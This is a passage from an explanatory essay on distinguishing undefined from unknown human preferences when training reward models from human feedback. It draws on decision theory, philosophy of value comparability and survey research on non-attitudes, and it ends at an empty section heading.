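# Telling undefined human preferences apart from unknown ones

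## The difference between an undefined preference and an unknown one

Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on human judgments. People say which of two outputs they prefer, and training makes outputs like the chosen ones more likely. The method works best when people already have preferences and the only difficulty is finding out what they are. On unfamiliar or morally hard questions, a person may have no settled view but will usually answer anyway. A model that has to predict what people want will encounter both unknown preferences and undefined ones.

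Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to move his elderly father into a care home, and the chatbot drafts two replies. Reply A recommends a course of action. Reply B sets out the considerations on each side and leaves the decision to the user. Two people, Ruth and Daniel, read the pair, and both say A is better. Ruth thinks someone who asks for advice should get some. She would pick A again next month, with B shown first, or under any fair rewording of the question. Daniel sees merit in both replies. He read A first, liked how direct it was, and then found B evasive. Had he read B first, he would have liked how careful it was, found A pushy, and picked B.

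The dataset now holds two identical rows. Adding a thousand more people who each answer once would not help, because every new row would have the same ambiguity. Asking Daniel for his reasons might not help much either. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson had people choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. When they explained their choices, they cited differences that did not exist, and nobody mentioned position.

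The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a *preference* as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular person ranks one thing above another. *Elicitation* is any procedure for getting people to state or show a preference, such as a survey question or a choice between two replies. *Knowing What You Want* (2011) calls it "an article of faith" among researchers that people have reasonably well-defined opinions, which careful questioning can bring out without altering them. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) argue instead that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and have to work out specific preferences from more basic values.

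An *unknown* preference is one that the person holds but the observer has not seen or inferred, as Ruth's was until she answered. A preference is *undefined* when the person has no settled view for an observer to find, either because none exists or because the answer depends on how the question is put, as Daniel's does. Enough of the right information makes an unknown preference known, but Daniel's would stay undefined even if the observer had a complete record of everything he had ever said. He lacks a settled view only on this question, and may have firm views about care homes.

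*Indifference* is different again. Mei has read both replies closely and judges them equally good. That is a settled judgment, even though she may toss a coin when the form makes her choose, and even though her coin tosses would look much like Daniel's answers. (The usual test is whether a small improvement to one reply would tip her choice.)

A preference that someone has but cannot report is harder to classify. Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, describes Katherine, who stands by her son's crib and wonders whether she wants another child. She feels that there is a fact of the matter and that it is important to find out, but she cannot say what it is. Several philosophers would say that she has failed to make up her mind or does not have the desire yet. Lawlor thinks that in many such cases the person is finding out what they want. Katherine notices that she lingers over the memory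 of holding a newborn and feels something like envy at an acquaintance's pregnancy. She tries saying "I want another child" to see whether it seems right.

If Lawlor is right, Katherine's preference is unknown, even to Katherine. If the other philosophers are right, it is undefined until she decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that reflection could fill in only one way from gaps that it could fill in several ways, where the outcome is undetermined. Katherine's feeling that there is an answer is some evidence for the first, but people can have that feeling and be wrong. Her later reports may not settle it either, because, as Lawlor notes, someone who never reaches an answer comes under pressure to adopt one that fits what she did, such as "I wanted it, but not enough". So for anyone building a detector, "I don't know what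 I want" could indicate either case.

### How models learn from human judgments

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages. First, raters paid by the developers read a prompt and two responses and choose the better one. The developers then train a reward model to predict those choices by assigning a single number to each response to a given prompt. Finally, they train another model, the one users will talk to, to produce responses that score highly.

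Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, sets it out, the formula turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A over B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two responses, and r(x, A) is the score the reward model gives to response A. P(A over B | x) is the probability that a rater who sees this prompt chooses A. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of about 1.1 for A gives 0.75. To fit the model, developers adjust r until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. Some interfaces let raters declare a tie or say how much better one response is, but Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before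 training.

The meaning of the probability depends on an assumption about raters. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), it is usually interpreted as the probability that a rater drawn at random from the population would choose A. Each response has a value, each rater adds a personal bias, and all the randomness comes from the biases. So 0.75 means that three raters in four would choose A. On this interpretation, every rater has a definite preference, and Daniel's bias happens to favor A.

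The theory behind a single score similarly assumes that a person can rank any two options or judge them equal. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that one numerical utility can represent preferences that obey a few axioms, and this assumption, called completeness, is one of them. Lambert thinks essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences drift while raters work and shift with context and framing.

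A prediction of 50% is hard to interpret because it can arise in several ways. The reward model may score A and B equally because it had too few comparisons of this kind to learn the views that people do hold. The public may be split, with half favoring A as firmly as Ruth does and half favoring B just as firmly. Everyone may be indifferent, like Mei. Or most people may be like Daniel.

More data of the same kind removes only the first of these possibilities. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) studied anonymous forced choices, where each label comes from an unidentified rater who has to pick a side. They proved that for any two populations that produce the same proportions of answers, a test that uses only these labels will be wrong at least half the time about one of them. For example, even if the observer knows the exact proportions, a 50/50 split fits a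 population of similar raters who all answer noisily, a population divided into two firm camps, and a population in which nobody has an either-or answer and everyone picks at random because they have to answer. The sensible response is to average out the noise in the first case, tailor the system to each camp in the second, and ask further and perhaps hold back in the third.

The proof still puts Mei and Daniel in the same category, for people without an either-or answer, which includes ties, abstentions, refusals and pairs that the person cannot compare. Adding a box marked "I can't rank these" would help only if respondents could reliably tell that state from uncertainty or indifference, as *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out. Katherine's example suggests that some cannot.

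### A notation with a value for "none"

The Bradley-Terry formula has no symbol for a rater without a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, which asks whether feedback data contain genuine preferences at all, supply one in an appendix. They write θ for the latent preference of one rater on one item, "latent" meaning that nobody observes it directly. It takes the value 0, 1 or ∅, which for a pair of replies amounts to A, B or "none". The observed answer is r(x, c), where x is now the item and c is the condition under which the rater answers: the timing, the framing, the order of the options, the wording of the instructions. (This r is an answer and has nothing to do with the reward model's score.)

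For Ruth, θ = A, and r is A under every condition. For Daniel, r is A when A comes first and B when B comes first. An observer who sees one answer under one condition cannot tell them apart, so Ghafouri and colleagues propose varying the condition and checking whether the answer holds. The check depends on an assumption:

P( r(x, c₁) = r(x, c₂) | θ ≠ ∅ ) ≈ 1

A person who has a preference will almost always give the same answer under two conditions that pose the same substantive question. Something like this has to be true for a changed answer to be evidence that the person has no preference. Some changes are hard to explain unless the preference is missing. For example, one rater scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

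But three values are too few. Indifference has no value of its own, so Mei, whose judgment is settled, would fail the check each time her coin landed differently. Mild preferences have no value either. Ghafouri and colleagues say that a rater who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can defensibly train on, but the only values available for that rater are A and "none". Katherine also breaks the assumption, since she may have a preference and still give inconsistent answers.

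The notation also has no separate state for constructed preferences, which people form while answering from whatever the question brings to mind. In the appendix, these appear only as a pattern in the answers, which typically change when the wording does. "Undefined" is therefore a wider term than ∅. It covers the rater who has no opinion and ticks a box to be cooperative, as well as Daniel, who cares about both directness and caution but weighs them differently depending on what he reads first.

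### Spread and muddle

AI safety researchers had a version of this distinction before anyone trained chatbots on ratings. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. The AI would have to extrapolate those wishes, and Yudkowsky needed terms for the ways the extrapolation could fail to give a clear answer.

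Yudkowsky uses *spread* for cases where the extrapolated wish becomes "unpredictable, intractable, or random", such as a person with a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* measures self-contradiction and inconsistency, as when the person would not want the banana if she got it but would complain indignantly if she didn't get it. He called these quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them.

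Spread and muddle correspond only roughly to "unknown" and "undefined". The 30% chance may depend on variables that are fixed but unknown, too hard to compute, or truly random, and only the first is simply a lack of information. Spread also covers decisions that humanity has not yet made, where there is nothing to discover yet and the AI should keep the options open. Muddle is closer to "undefined", although a person can lack a view without contradicting herself. Daniel's case could count as either. An observer who does not know which reply he will read first can only give odds on his answer, which looks like spread, while one who has seen him answer in both orders sees an inconsistency, which looks like muddle.

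Yudkowsky gave muddled opposition to a proposal less weight. Spread and muddle both add to what he called chaos, and a young AI that finds too much chaos "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way.

### Why the remedies differ

The distinction between undefined and unknown preferences doesn't matter if a model is only used to forecast the next answer. If nobody knows which reply Daniel will see first, 50% is the right forecast for him, just as it is for a stranger drawn from an evenly split public. Ignoring the distinction causes problems when someone treats the forecast as a statement of what a person wants and builds a system to act on it.

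When a preference is unknown, the remedy is to ask more, and one good question may be enough for someone like Ruth. Daniel will also answer each further question, but his answers can agree with one another for reasons that have nothing to do with him. If the interface always puts the more direct reply first, he may choose it ten times out of ten. A model trained on those choices would predict with great confidence that he likes directness, when he was only responding to the layout of the page. Common practice does little to guard against this. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) observes that studies of people's moral views for AI tools typically survey each participant only once. In its own study, participants decided who should get a scarce kidney in ten sessions over two weeks, and only the order of presentation changed.

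When a preference is undefined, the remedy is to stop treating the answers as evidence of a settled view. But a developer who is allowed to set answers aside as "undefined" can also set aside answers that are merely unwelcome. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) raises this worry about any attempt to correct feedback for behavioral effects, and asks whether the "true" values behind such a correction correspond to anything real. If a detector wrongly marks Ruth's view as undefined, the developer will disregard a preference she does have.

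A person's answers are still useful after their preference has been correctly labelled undefined. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about these even where they are a poor target for training. Although Daniel's two answers do not show which reply he prefers, they suggest that he wants advice to be both direct and careful. A developer could use that to write a better reply than either.

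## Deciding what counts as undefined

Anyone building a detector has to decide which answers it should flag. At least five conditions can leave a person without a clear answer to "which do you prefer?", and the detector should flag only some of them.

A shopper reaching for one of two identical tins of tomatoes is indifferent, and a penny off either tin would decide the matter. A music student who can rank orchestras and can rank law firms, but cannot place any orchestra above, below or level with any law firm, has an *incomplete* ranking. A flat-hunter who picks the cheap flat over the central one, the central one over the large one and the large one over the cheap one has a *contradictory* ranking, or cycle. A commuter's preference is *vague* if she clearly prefers the train when it takes twenty minutes and the car when the train takes two hours, but there is no exact minute at which her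 preference changes. Finally, a preference may *depend on wording*. A customer may accept a "cash discount" and object to a "credit surcharge" when the two prices are the same. (Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, repeat an old report that the credit card lobby insisted on the first label.)

Indifference should not count as an undefined preference, and it seems to be common. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose one or more pairs of gift cards from each of 50 menus. The choices of 100 of them came close to following a consistent ranking, and 83% of those rankings contained at least one tie. Participants had no way to report that two options were hard to rank, so some of the ties may be undefined preferences. Even so, a detector that treated every tie as undefined would probably flag many people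 who are indifferent.

Cycles are a special case. The flat-hunter has a definite answer about each pair of flats, so only his choice among all three is undefined. A reward model that gives each option a single score cannot reproduce his answers, but asking him again about any one pair would not reveal a problem.

The other three conditions are harder to tell apart, and one person can be in several at once. Daniel, for example, may have an incomplete ranking and let the order of the replies decide the choices it leaves open.

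### The small-improvement test

The usual way to tell indifference from an undefined preference is to make one option slightly better and ask again. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, credit the idea to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who published it in 1974. The best-known version, from Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang, compares careers as a clarinetist and a lawyer.

Suppose Nora could have either career and reports no preference between them. Call the clarinet career C and the law career L, and let C+ be the same clarinet career with ten dollars a year more. She prefers C+ to C, since the two differ only in pay. If she were indifferent between C and L, the rest would follow:

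1. Nora is indifferent between C and L.
2. She prefers C+ to C.
3. If she is indifferent between two things, whatever she prefers to one she also prefers to the other. (This follows from transitivity.)
4. So she prefers C+ to L.

If Nora were indifferent, an extra ten dollars should be enough to make her choose to be a clarinetist. Most people in her position would find that absurd and would be as stuck as before. If Nora is still stuck, and her preferences are transitive, she was not indifferent.

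The test does not show that Nora has no preference, because she may have one she hasn't noticed. Suppose she prefers law and would need an extra $2,000 a year to give it up, but has not realized this. Then she prefers L to C+ and C+ to C, and the raise is too small to change which career she prefers. If asked to compare L with either C or C+, she would say she can't tell, just as someone with a gap in her ranking would. Dorr and colleagues think the usual argument goes wrong here, because people confuse having no *known* preference with having no preference.

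A larger raise would not show whether her preference is undefined or just unknown, either. A raise of about $2,000 should outweigh a hidden preference for law, whereas someone with no defined preference might stay undecided over a wide range of salaries. But someone who cannot tell which career she prefers may also be unable to tell when her preference has changed, so she could stay undecided over the same range.

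The size of the improvement also matters because an indifferent person can look undecided if the improvement is too small. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) describes the chair of a hiring committee who remarks that two candidates have equally good CVs. A pedant asks whether one more class as a teaching assistant would have put the first candidate ahead. The objection is silly because "equally good" in ordinary speech covers a band of small differences. Some economists build such a band into their models by supposing that a person prefers x to y only when the utility of x exceeds that of y by more than some noticeable amount δ. A test on real people therefore needs an improvement larger than δ, but not so large that it outweighs every other consideration.

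### Utility theory without complete rankings

Economists have long doubted the assumption of completeness. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who relied on it, called it "very dubious" as an idealization. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) thought it inaccurate as a description of real life and hard to accept even as an ideal, and developed a theory without it.

In Aumann's theory a utility function still assigns numbers to options, but the numbers can be read in only one direction. If a person prefers x to y, then x has the higher number. The reverse does not hold, because two options that the person cannot rank also receive numbers, and one of the numbers may be higher. The same caution applies to reward models, which score every response whether or not anyone has a view about it. (One of the theorems was false as first stated, and Aumann (1964) repaired it by adding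 stronger conditions.)

Manolo Sr. (2002), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, a paper signed with a pseudonym, replaced the single utility function with a set of them, U. For lotteries x and y, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with probabilities attached:

x is at least as good as y for the person if and only if E[u(x)] ≥ E[u(y)] for every u in U

E[u(x)] is the expected utility of x according to u. The person ranks two options only if all the functions agree on their order. Suppose Nora has two functions, one that stresses artistic satisfaction and one that stresses security. They give the clarinet career (C) scores of 8 and 4, the same career with a raise (C+) scores of 8.1 and 4.1, and law (L) scores of 5 and 7. Both functions rank C+ above C, but the first ranks L below both clarinet careers and the second ranks it above them. So the raise improves the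 clarinet career without making it better than law, which is the pattern the small-improvement test is meant to detect.

But the same mathematics also describes an observer who lacks information. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that begin with every ranking a person might have, discard those that conflict with what the person has said, and accept a conclusion only if all the remaining rankings support it. If Nora has one utility function and the observer has narrowed it down to two, the observer's conclusions will have the same gap between law and music, but the gap will come from the observer's uncertainty rather than from a disagreement within Nora.

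*Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Amartya Sen, 1997) draws a similar distinction between two kinds of incomplete ranking. Incompleteness is *tentative* when more information or thought might settle how to rank a pair, and *assertive* when someone claims that the pair cannot be ranked. An unknown preference leaves a tentative gap in the observer's picture of a person's ranking. But the person's own ranking can also be tentatively incomplete, so Sen's distinction does not quite match the one between unknown and undefined preferences. If Katherine has not decided whether she wants another child but would after more thought, her ranking is only tentatively incomplete, yet she has no preference today for an observer to find.

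### Signs of indecision in choices

Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, explains why choices are harder to interpret if we don't assume that preferences are complete. Under that assumption, a person who chooses x over y likes x at least as much as y. If we drop it, the person may have been undecided and picked x only because they had to choose something.

Sen's distinction between optimal and maximal options, which he returns to in *Reason and Justice*, shows why such a choice can be sensible. An optimal option is at least as good as every alternative, while a maximal option is one that no alternative is better than. If Nora cannot rank law and music, neither career is optimal but both are maximal, and she can reasonably take either.

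Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, show that choices can still distinguish indifference from indecision if the observer sees enough of them. Suppose Nora finds both C and L acceptable when those are the only options, and someone then adds C+, a better version of C. If she was indifferent, C+ beats both and she should always choose it. If she was undecided, C+ replaces C but L stays acceptable. The standard axiom of rational choice forbids the second pattern. It says that if C and L are both acceptable as a pair, and L is still acceptable on the longer menu, then C is acceptable there too. Eliaz and Ok relax the axiom to allow for indecision.

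The same reasoning applies to how often someone picks each option. In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) consider a case that, restated with Nora's careers, involves someone who picks L half the time against either C or C+, but always picks C+ over C. If the randomness came only from indifference, L would have to be level with both C and C+, which is impossible in a transitive ranking that puts C+ above C. They find it much more reasonable to suppose that the person is undecided about L.

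This rules out stable indifference but leaves several other explanations. Ok and Tserenjigmid list changing tastes, mistakes and wandering attention among the causes of random choice that they do not study. Someone who wants security on Mondays and art on Tuesdays could produce the same frequencies while having a clear preference every day.

### Whether one option is always better

Philosophers have mostly discussed whether one career must be *better* than the other or the two equally good. That question is about value rather than Nora's preference, and she might prefer the clarinet without being sure that it is the better career. But if questions about value often have no answer, a thoughtful person may have nothing to base a preference on.

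Raz holds that the two careers are *incomparable*. Musical satisfaction and financial security are different kinds of goods, and nothing about either determines how much of one makes up for a given loss of the other, which any overall ranking would require. The careers are not equal either, because if they were, adding ten dollars to one would make it better, and it does not. If Raz is right, an adviser who knew everything about both careers would still have no ranking to report, and a detector would be correct to mark the comparison as undefined.

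Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, denies that valuable things are ever incomparable and argues that there are more ways to compare them than people suppose. In later work she calls the extra relation *parity*. She starts with a law career so miserable that it is plainly worse than the clarinet career, C. She then improves it a few dollars at a time until it matches L. It is hard to believe that one small raise could make two comparable careers incomparable, so L and C must be comparable. Yet the small-improvement argument suggests that neither is better and that they are not equal. Chang concludes that they are "on a par". On this view, parity is something to detect, and a detector would need it as a fourth answer alongside "better", "worse" and "equal".

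John Broome thinks the hard cases are *vague*. As the clarinetist's salary rises from almost nothing to a fortune, law is better at first and music is better at the end. If there were a zone of incomparability in between, it would presumably have blurred edges, as most such zones do. At the upper edge, it would be false that law is better but not quite false that music is better. Broome argues that this asymmetry is enough to make music better, so the edge cannot be blurred. Since a perfectly sharp edge is hard to believe in, he rejects the zone. He concludes instead that there is a range of salaries in which "music is better" is neither definitely true nor definitely false. A detector could then report a degree at most, and where to draw the line would be partly a matter of convention.

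Dorr and colleagues share much of Broome's diagnosis but reject this argument for it. They imagine a sculptor soldering a crown onto a bronze statue, when it is unclear whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, so by Broome's principle the statue would have to be heavier than the original bronze. By the same principle, the original bronze and crown together would have to be heavier than the statue. The statue would therefore have to include only part of the crown, which is clearly wrong.

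Their own case for comparability rests on ordinary reasoning. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, everyone infers that Kyle's is better, and that inference would fail if the papers could be incomparable. They also rely on the principle that a good thing is better than a thing that isn't good. Suppose career C+ is just good enough to count as good, career C just misses, and L is a third career. If L is good, it is better than C. If L is not good, C+ is better than L. Either way, L is comparable with at least one of them. Defenders of incomparability would have to say that the options in these hard cases are always all good or all not good, and then say the same about "very good" and "extremely good".

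*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to the arguments from this principle. Accepting comparability also has a drawback. Dorr and colleagues allow that a single cent can separate a good career from one that isn't, but they regard this as no stranger than other consequences of using vague words. If they are right, every comparison of careers has an answer, though people may be unable to find it in hard cases.

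### From what is better to what a person prefers

Dorr and colleagues extend the argument to preferences in their 2021 paper, proposing that someone prefers x to y exactly when they like x more than y. "She likes the vanilla more, but she doesn't prefer it" sounds like a contradiction, and the natural way to say "I prefer tea to coffee" in Irish is closer to "tea is better with me than coffee". If "likes more" obeys the same logic as "better", then anyone, rational or not, who has any preferences about each of two things must prefer one of them or be indifferent. The "none" value in the notation of Ghafouri and colleagues would then describe almost nobody, and Daniel would prefer one of the two replies or be indifferent between them, without knowing it.

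The argument also rules out cyclic preferences, since "likes more" is transitive, so the flat-hunter's three choices would have to reflect something other than his preferences. Many decision theorists avoid these conclusions by defining a preference as a disposition to choose or as a judgment that one thing is better. Both definitions allow gaps, but Dorr and colleagues argue that neither matches what the word "prefer" means.

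They may be right about the word, but a developer needs something that shows up in a person's answers and that a system can act on. If Daniel likes one reply slightly more but this has no steady effect on what he says or chooses, asking him again won't reveal it.

### The money pump

Another objection is that incomplete preferences are irrational because they expose people to losses. Suppose Nora holds an offer of C+. She has no preference between C+ and L, so she may swap C+ for L. She has no preference between L and C either, so she may then swap L for C. She would then have C, which she likes less than C+. Someone with complete and transitive preferences would never lose out this way.

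One reply is that Nora's preferences permit these swaps but do not require them. In this respect she is better off than the flat-hunter, who prefers each new flat to the last and would pay for every swap around the circle. Nora can also protect herself with a rule of never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up. After trading C+ for L, she would refuse to swap L for C.

Critics answer that the rule makes her choices depend on her past, because she would refuse C after giving up C+ but might accept it otherwise. They add that after the first swap she acts just like someone who ranks law above C. Defenders can accept both points, because the rule is a way of keeping track of earlier choices. If Nora had started with a better-paid law offer, she would end up treating the clarinet career as the one to keep.

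The dispute is about what preferences rational people should have. Even if the money pump proves that Nora ought to have a complete ranking, she may not have one, and a detector has to deal with the preferences people actually have.

### A working definition

Since these disputes are unresolved, a detector needs a definition that works whichever side is right. Cailloux and Destercke offer a starting point. They count an attraction to one option as a preference only if it lasts for a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in context, meaning changes that leave the description of the options unchanged.

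To make this testable, a developer can list the conditions to vary, such as the order of the options, several fair wordings and a few dates. Let p(A, B; c) be the probability that the person chooses A over B under condition c, and let t be a threshold such as 0.75. Then:

- The preference is *settled* if the same option wins with probability of at least t under every condition on the list.
- The person is *indifferent* if neither option wins in that way, but a small improvement to either one makes it win under every condition.
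- The preference is *undefined* in all other cases.

An unknown preference is then a settled one that the observer has not yet seen. Ruth's preference is settled, Mei is indifferent and Daniel's preference is undefined. Someone who picks A three times in four under every condition has a settled but mild preference. A person who always picks A under three wordings and never under the fourth also picks it three times in four overall, but does not have a settled preference.

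A follower of Raz can read "undefined" as a sign of a gap, and a follower of Chang can read it as a possible sign of parity. On Broome's view the boundary is vague, so the threshold would be a convention. Dorr and colleagues could say that the label applies to people whose preferences do not reliably guide their answers.

The definition does not distinguish a missing preference from one that is hidden even from the person who has it. If Katherine does want another child but her answers waver, her preference counts as undefined until her answers settle. Weak preferences can also fall on the wrong side of the threshold, and the definition does not detect cycles because it applies to one pair of options at a time.

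The result also depends on the list of conditions. Somebody has to decide which changes are irrelevant, and a developer who varies nothing will find that almost every preference is settled. Even with a good list, a person's preference can look settled because they remember and repeat an earlier answer, whether or not they held a view when they gave it. If a person learns something between two dates and changes their mind for a good reason, their preference will look undefined unless the developer checks for that.

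## What surveys show about answers given without an opinion

Political scientists ran into Daniel's problem long before AI developers did. When they interviewed the same voters twice, many took one side of an issue the first time and the other side the second time. Some of these voters had changed their minds, and some had probably misread the question. Others may have had no opinion and answered anyway, which survey researchers call giving a *non-attitude*. Researchers still disagree about how many answers are non-attitudes. The dispute matters for a detector because each side has proposed a way to recognize them, and people building a detector can learn from how most of these proposals fail.

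### Voters who seemed to toss coins

The University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed a sample of American adults in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Interviewers read out statements on eight policy issues, including school desegregation, guaranteed jobs and foreign aid, and said they did not expect everyone to have an opinion on every issue. People who had an opinion picked an answer from a card that ran from strong agreement to strong disagreement.

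The political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of these interviews in 1964. On a typical issue, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side two years later, when ten would have done so by chance. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the debate that followed, puts the correlations between one interview and the next at .3 to .5, where 0 means the first answer doesn't help predict the second and 1 means everyone kept their place relative to everyone else. Party loyalty was far more stable than these answers.

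Converse doubted that so many voters had changed their minds. The totals for and against each policy barely moved, so conversions in one direction would have had to cancel those in the other almost exactly. People's answers in 1956 also predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as their answers in 1958 did. If opinions had drifted at a steady rate, a correlation of .4 over two years, for example, would have fallen to about .16 over four (.4 × .4).

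Converse proposed that some people have a fixed view and report it every time, while everyone else answers at random. If so, answers should be as consistent between surveys four years apart as between surveys two years apart, because the fixed views don't change and the random answers are unrelated over any interval.

Under Converse's model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must be answering at random, so their 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers. Those who did not switch are a mixture of people with fixed views and people who chose the same side twice by chance. Converse tested this on the issue he thought most likely to fit, whether the government should "leave things like electric power and housing for private businessmen to handle". The model predicted a correlation between 1958 and 1960 answers of .00 for the switchers and .47 for the rest. The actual correlations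 were .004 and .49.

He calculated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on that issue. The other seven issues fitted less closely, which he attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds.

Random-looking answers could also come from people who care about an issue and are exactly torn. Converse found it absurd to suppose that one question had left most of the public perfectly balanced and almost nobody leaning slightly one way. He also guessed that if an interviewer made the statement a little easier or harder to agree with, torn people would move to one side, while people with no opinion would keep answering at random. This test for telling the two groups apart is very close to the small-improvement test for Nora's careers, but Converse did not run it.

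### Firm views and vague questions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, showed that the same correlations can arise when voters do have stable opinions. A voter may want the government to build houses but not to run power stations. The question about electric power and housing gives her no way to say so. She agrees in one interview because she is thinking of power stations, and disagrees in the next because she is thinking of houses. If every answer is a fixed position plus a fresh error of this kind, the correlations will be low, and a longer gap between interviews will not lower them further.

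Researchers can correct for such errors if they have three interviews. Let ρ be the *reliability* of a question, the share of the variation in answers that reflects lasting differences between people rather than error. Let s be the correlation between people's true positions two years apart. In the simplest version of the correction:

two-year correlation = ρ × s
four-year correlation = ρ × s × s

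Suppose the two-year correlation is .40 and the four-year correlation is .38. Dividing the second by the first gives s = .95, and ρ is then .42. Voters appear to keep few of their opinions from one interview to the next if we use the raw figures, but nearly all of them if we use the corrected ones. Achen applied a correction of this general type to Converse's data and attributed nearly all of the inconsistency to vague questions rather than to the respondents.

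If people without opinions were causing the instability, it should have been worst among the uninformed, but Achen found only slight differences in how well different kinds of people understood the questions. According to Smith, a later analysis by Robert Erikson found no link between consistency and education, political interest or political knowledge, and Smith himself found essentially the same. Converse had contrasted the public with candidates for Congress, whose opinions were much more consistent with one another, but he had reworded the questions for the candidates because they found the simple versions hard to answer.

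The correction is seriously limited, however, as a way to detect missing opinions. A voter who tosses a fair coin at every interview has an average position exactly in the middle, and it never changes, so the formula counts him as having a perfectly stable view and a large error. If the public consisted of Converse's two groups, the corrected correlation would still be close to 1. A high value therefore shows that people are not drifting, but some of them may still have no opinion.

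Converse had anticipated the complaint that the questions were bad. He argued that if a question works perfectly for some people and not at all for others, the question alone cannot be at fault. He also looked at people who had raised an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the standard question on that issue were much more stable, almost as stable as party loyalty.

Smith also checked whether people's answers on power and housing fitted their answers on other domestic issues. Among people who had kept to one side, the average association was .45 in 1956 and .41 in 1958 (on a scale where 0 means none). Among switchers it was .09 and .13, so their answers on this issue had little to do with their answers on the others, much as Converse would expect. The contrast was weaker across all eight issues, where Erikson found an average of .60 for people who kept to one side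 and .29 for switchers. The switchers' average is too high if they answer purely at random. Smith concluded that there is probably a continuum from no opinion through weak and changeable opinions to firm ones.

His review also suggests that general measures of political interest had predicted so little because people have opinions about some issues and not others. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who ran many experiments on question wording, found that people were more consistent on issues they called important. A detector that gives each rater a single score for how informed or careful they are would therefore often miss whether the rater has thought about the particular question being asked.

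### Answering from what comes to mind

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) rejected Converse and Achen's shared assumption that someone who has an opinion on an issue has a single, stable one. They argued that most people have conflicting *considerations* on most issues, meaning reasons for favoring one side or the other. When asked a question, people recall some of their considerations, especially ones they have thought about recently, and answer with the average of those.

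A teacher surveyed in May 1987 strongly favored higher government spending because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted spending cut because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. Converse would have to say that the teacher had no opinion, and Achen would have to say that both answers reflected one fixed opinion. Neither description seems right, because the teacher gave a sincere reason each time.

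Interviewers questioned 457 people, including the teacher, in May and reached 360 of them again in June. The questions covered guaranteed jobs, government services and aid to Black Americans. Half of the sample answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. The other half talked through the ideas in the question before answering. Between 36% and 48% of the first group showed some sign of conflict, depending on the issue, compared with about three-quarters of the second group.

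People with conflicting considerations gave less stable answers. On guaranteed jobs, 91% of those in the first group whose remarks all pointed the same way across both interviews gave the same answer both times. Only about half did so among the few whose remarks were evenly balanced. But using the remarks from a single interview, Zaller and Feldman could predict almost nothing about who would switch. The teacher sounded sure of the answer both times. Asking raters to explain their choices once would therefore miss many of the people whose next explanation will point the other way.

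Getting people to think first did not help either. Zaller and Feldman expected more stable answers from the group that had talked through each question beforehand. They found no such gain, and among the least informed the answers were less stable. (That comparison is not clean, because only the other group had an explicit way to opt out of a question, and many uninformed people took it.)

Their theory does explain why the order of questions matters so much. In a Cold War experiment that they recount, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, the figure rose to 73%. So for at least a third of the public, the answer depended on the question before it. In later experiments on other issues, changing the order shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who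 said that they had mixed feelings about an issue and that it was important to them. Other people's answers did not shift. Asking people whether they have mixed feelings is therefore more useful than asking them to explain their reasons.

A person can have conflicting considerations and still have a defined preference. Suppose 80% of a voter's considerations favor more spending, and she answers from the first one that comes to mind. She will favor more spending 80% of the time. By the working definition, her preference is mild but settled, as long as question wording and order make no difference. If asking about waste first is enough to reverse her usual answer, her preference is undefined.

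The teacher probably belongs in the second category, at least on total spending. Narrower questions, about money for schools or the size of the bureaucracy, might well have drawn the same answers from the teacher in both May and June. Someone who has never thought about government spending would only guess at those questions too. The working definition calls both people's preferences undefined, but a developer could learn a good deal about what the teacher wants and almost nothing about what the other person wants.

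### Opinions about laws that do not exist

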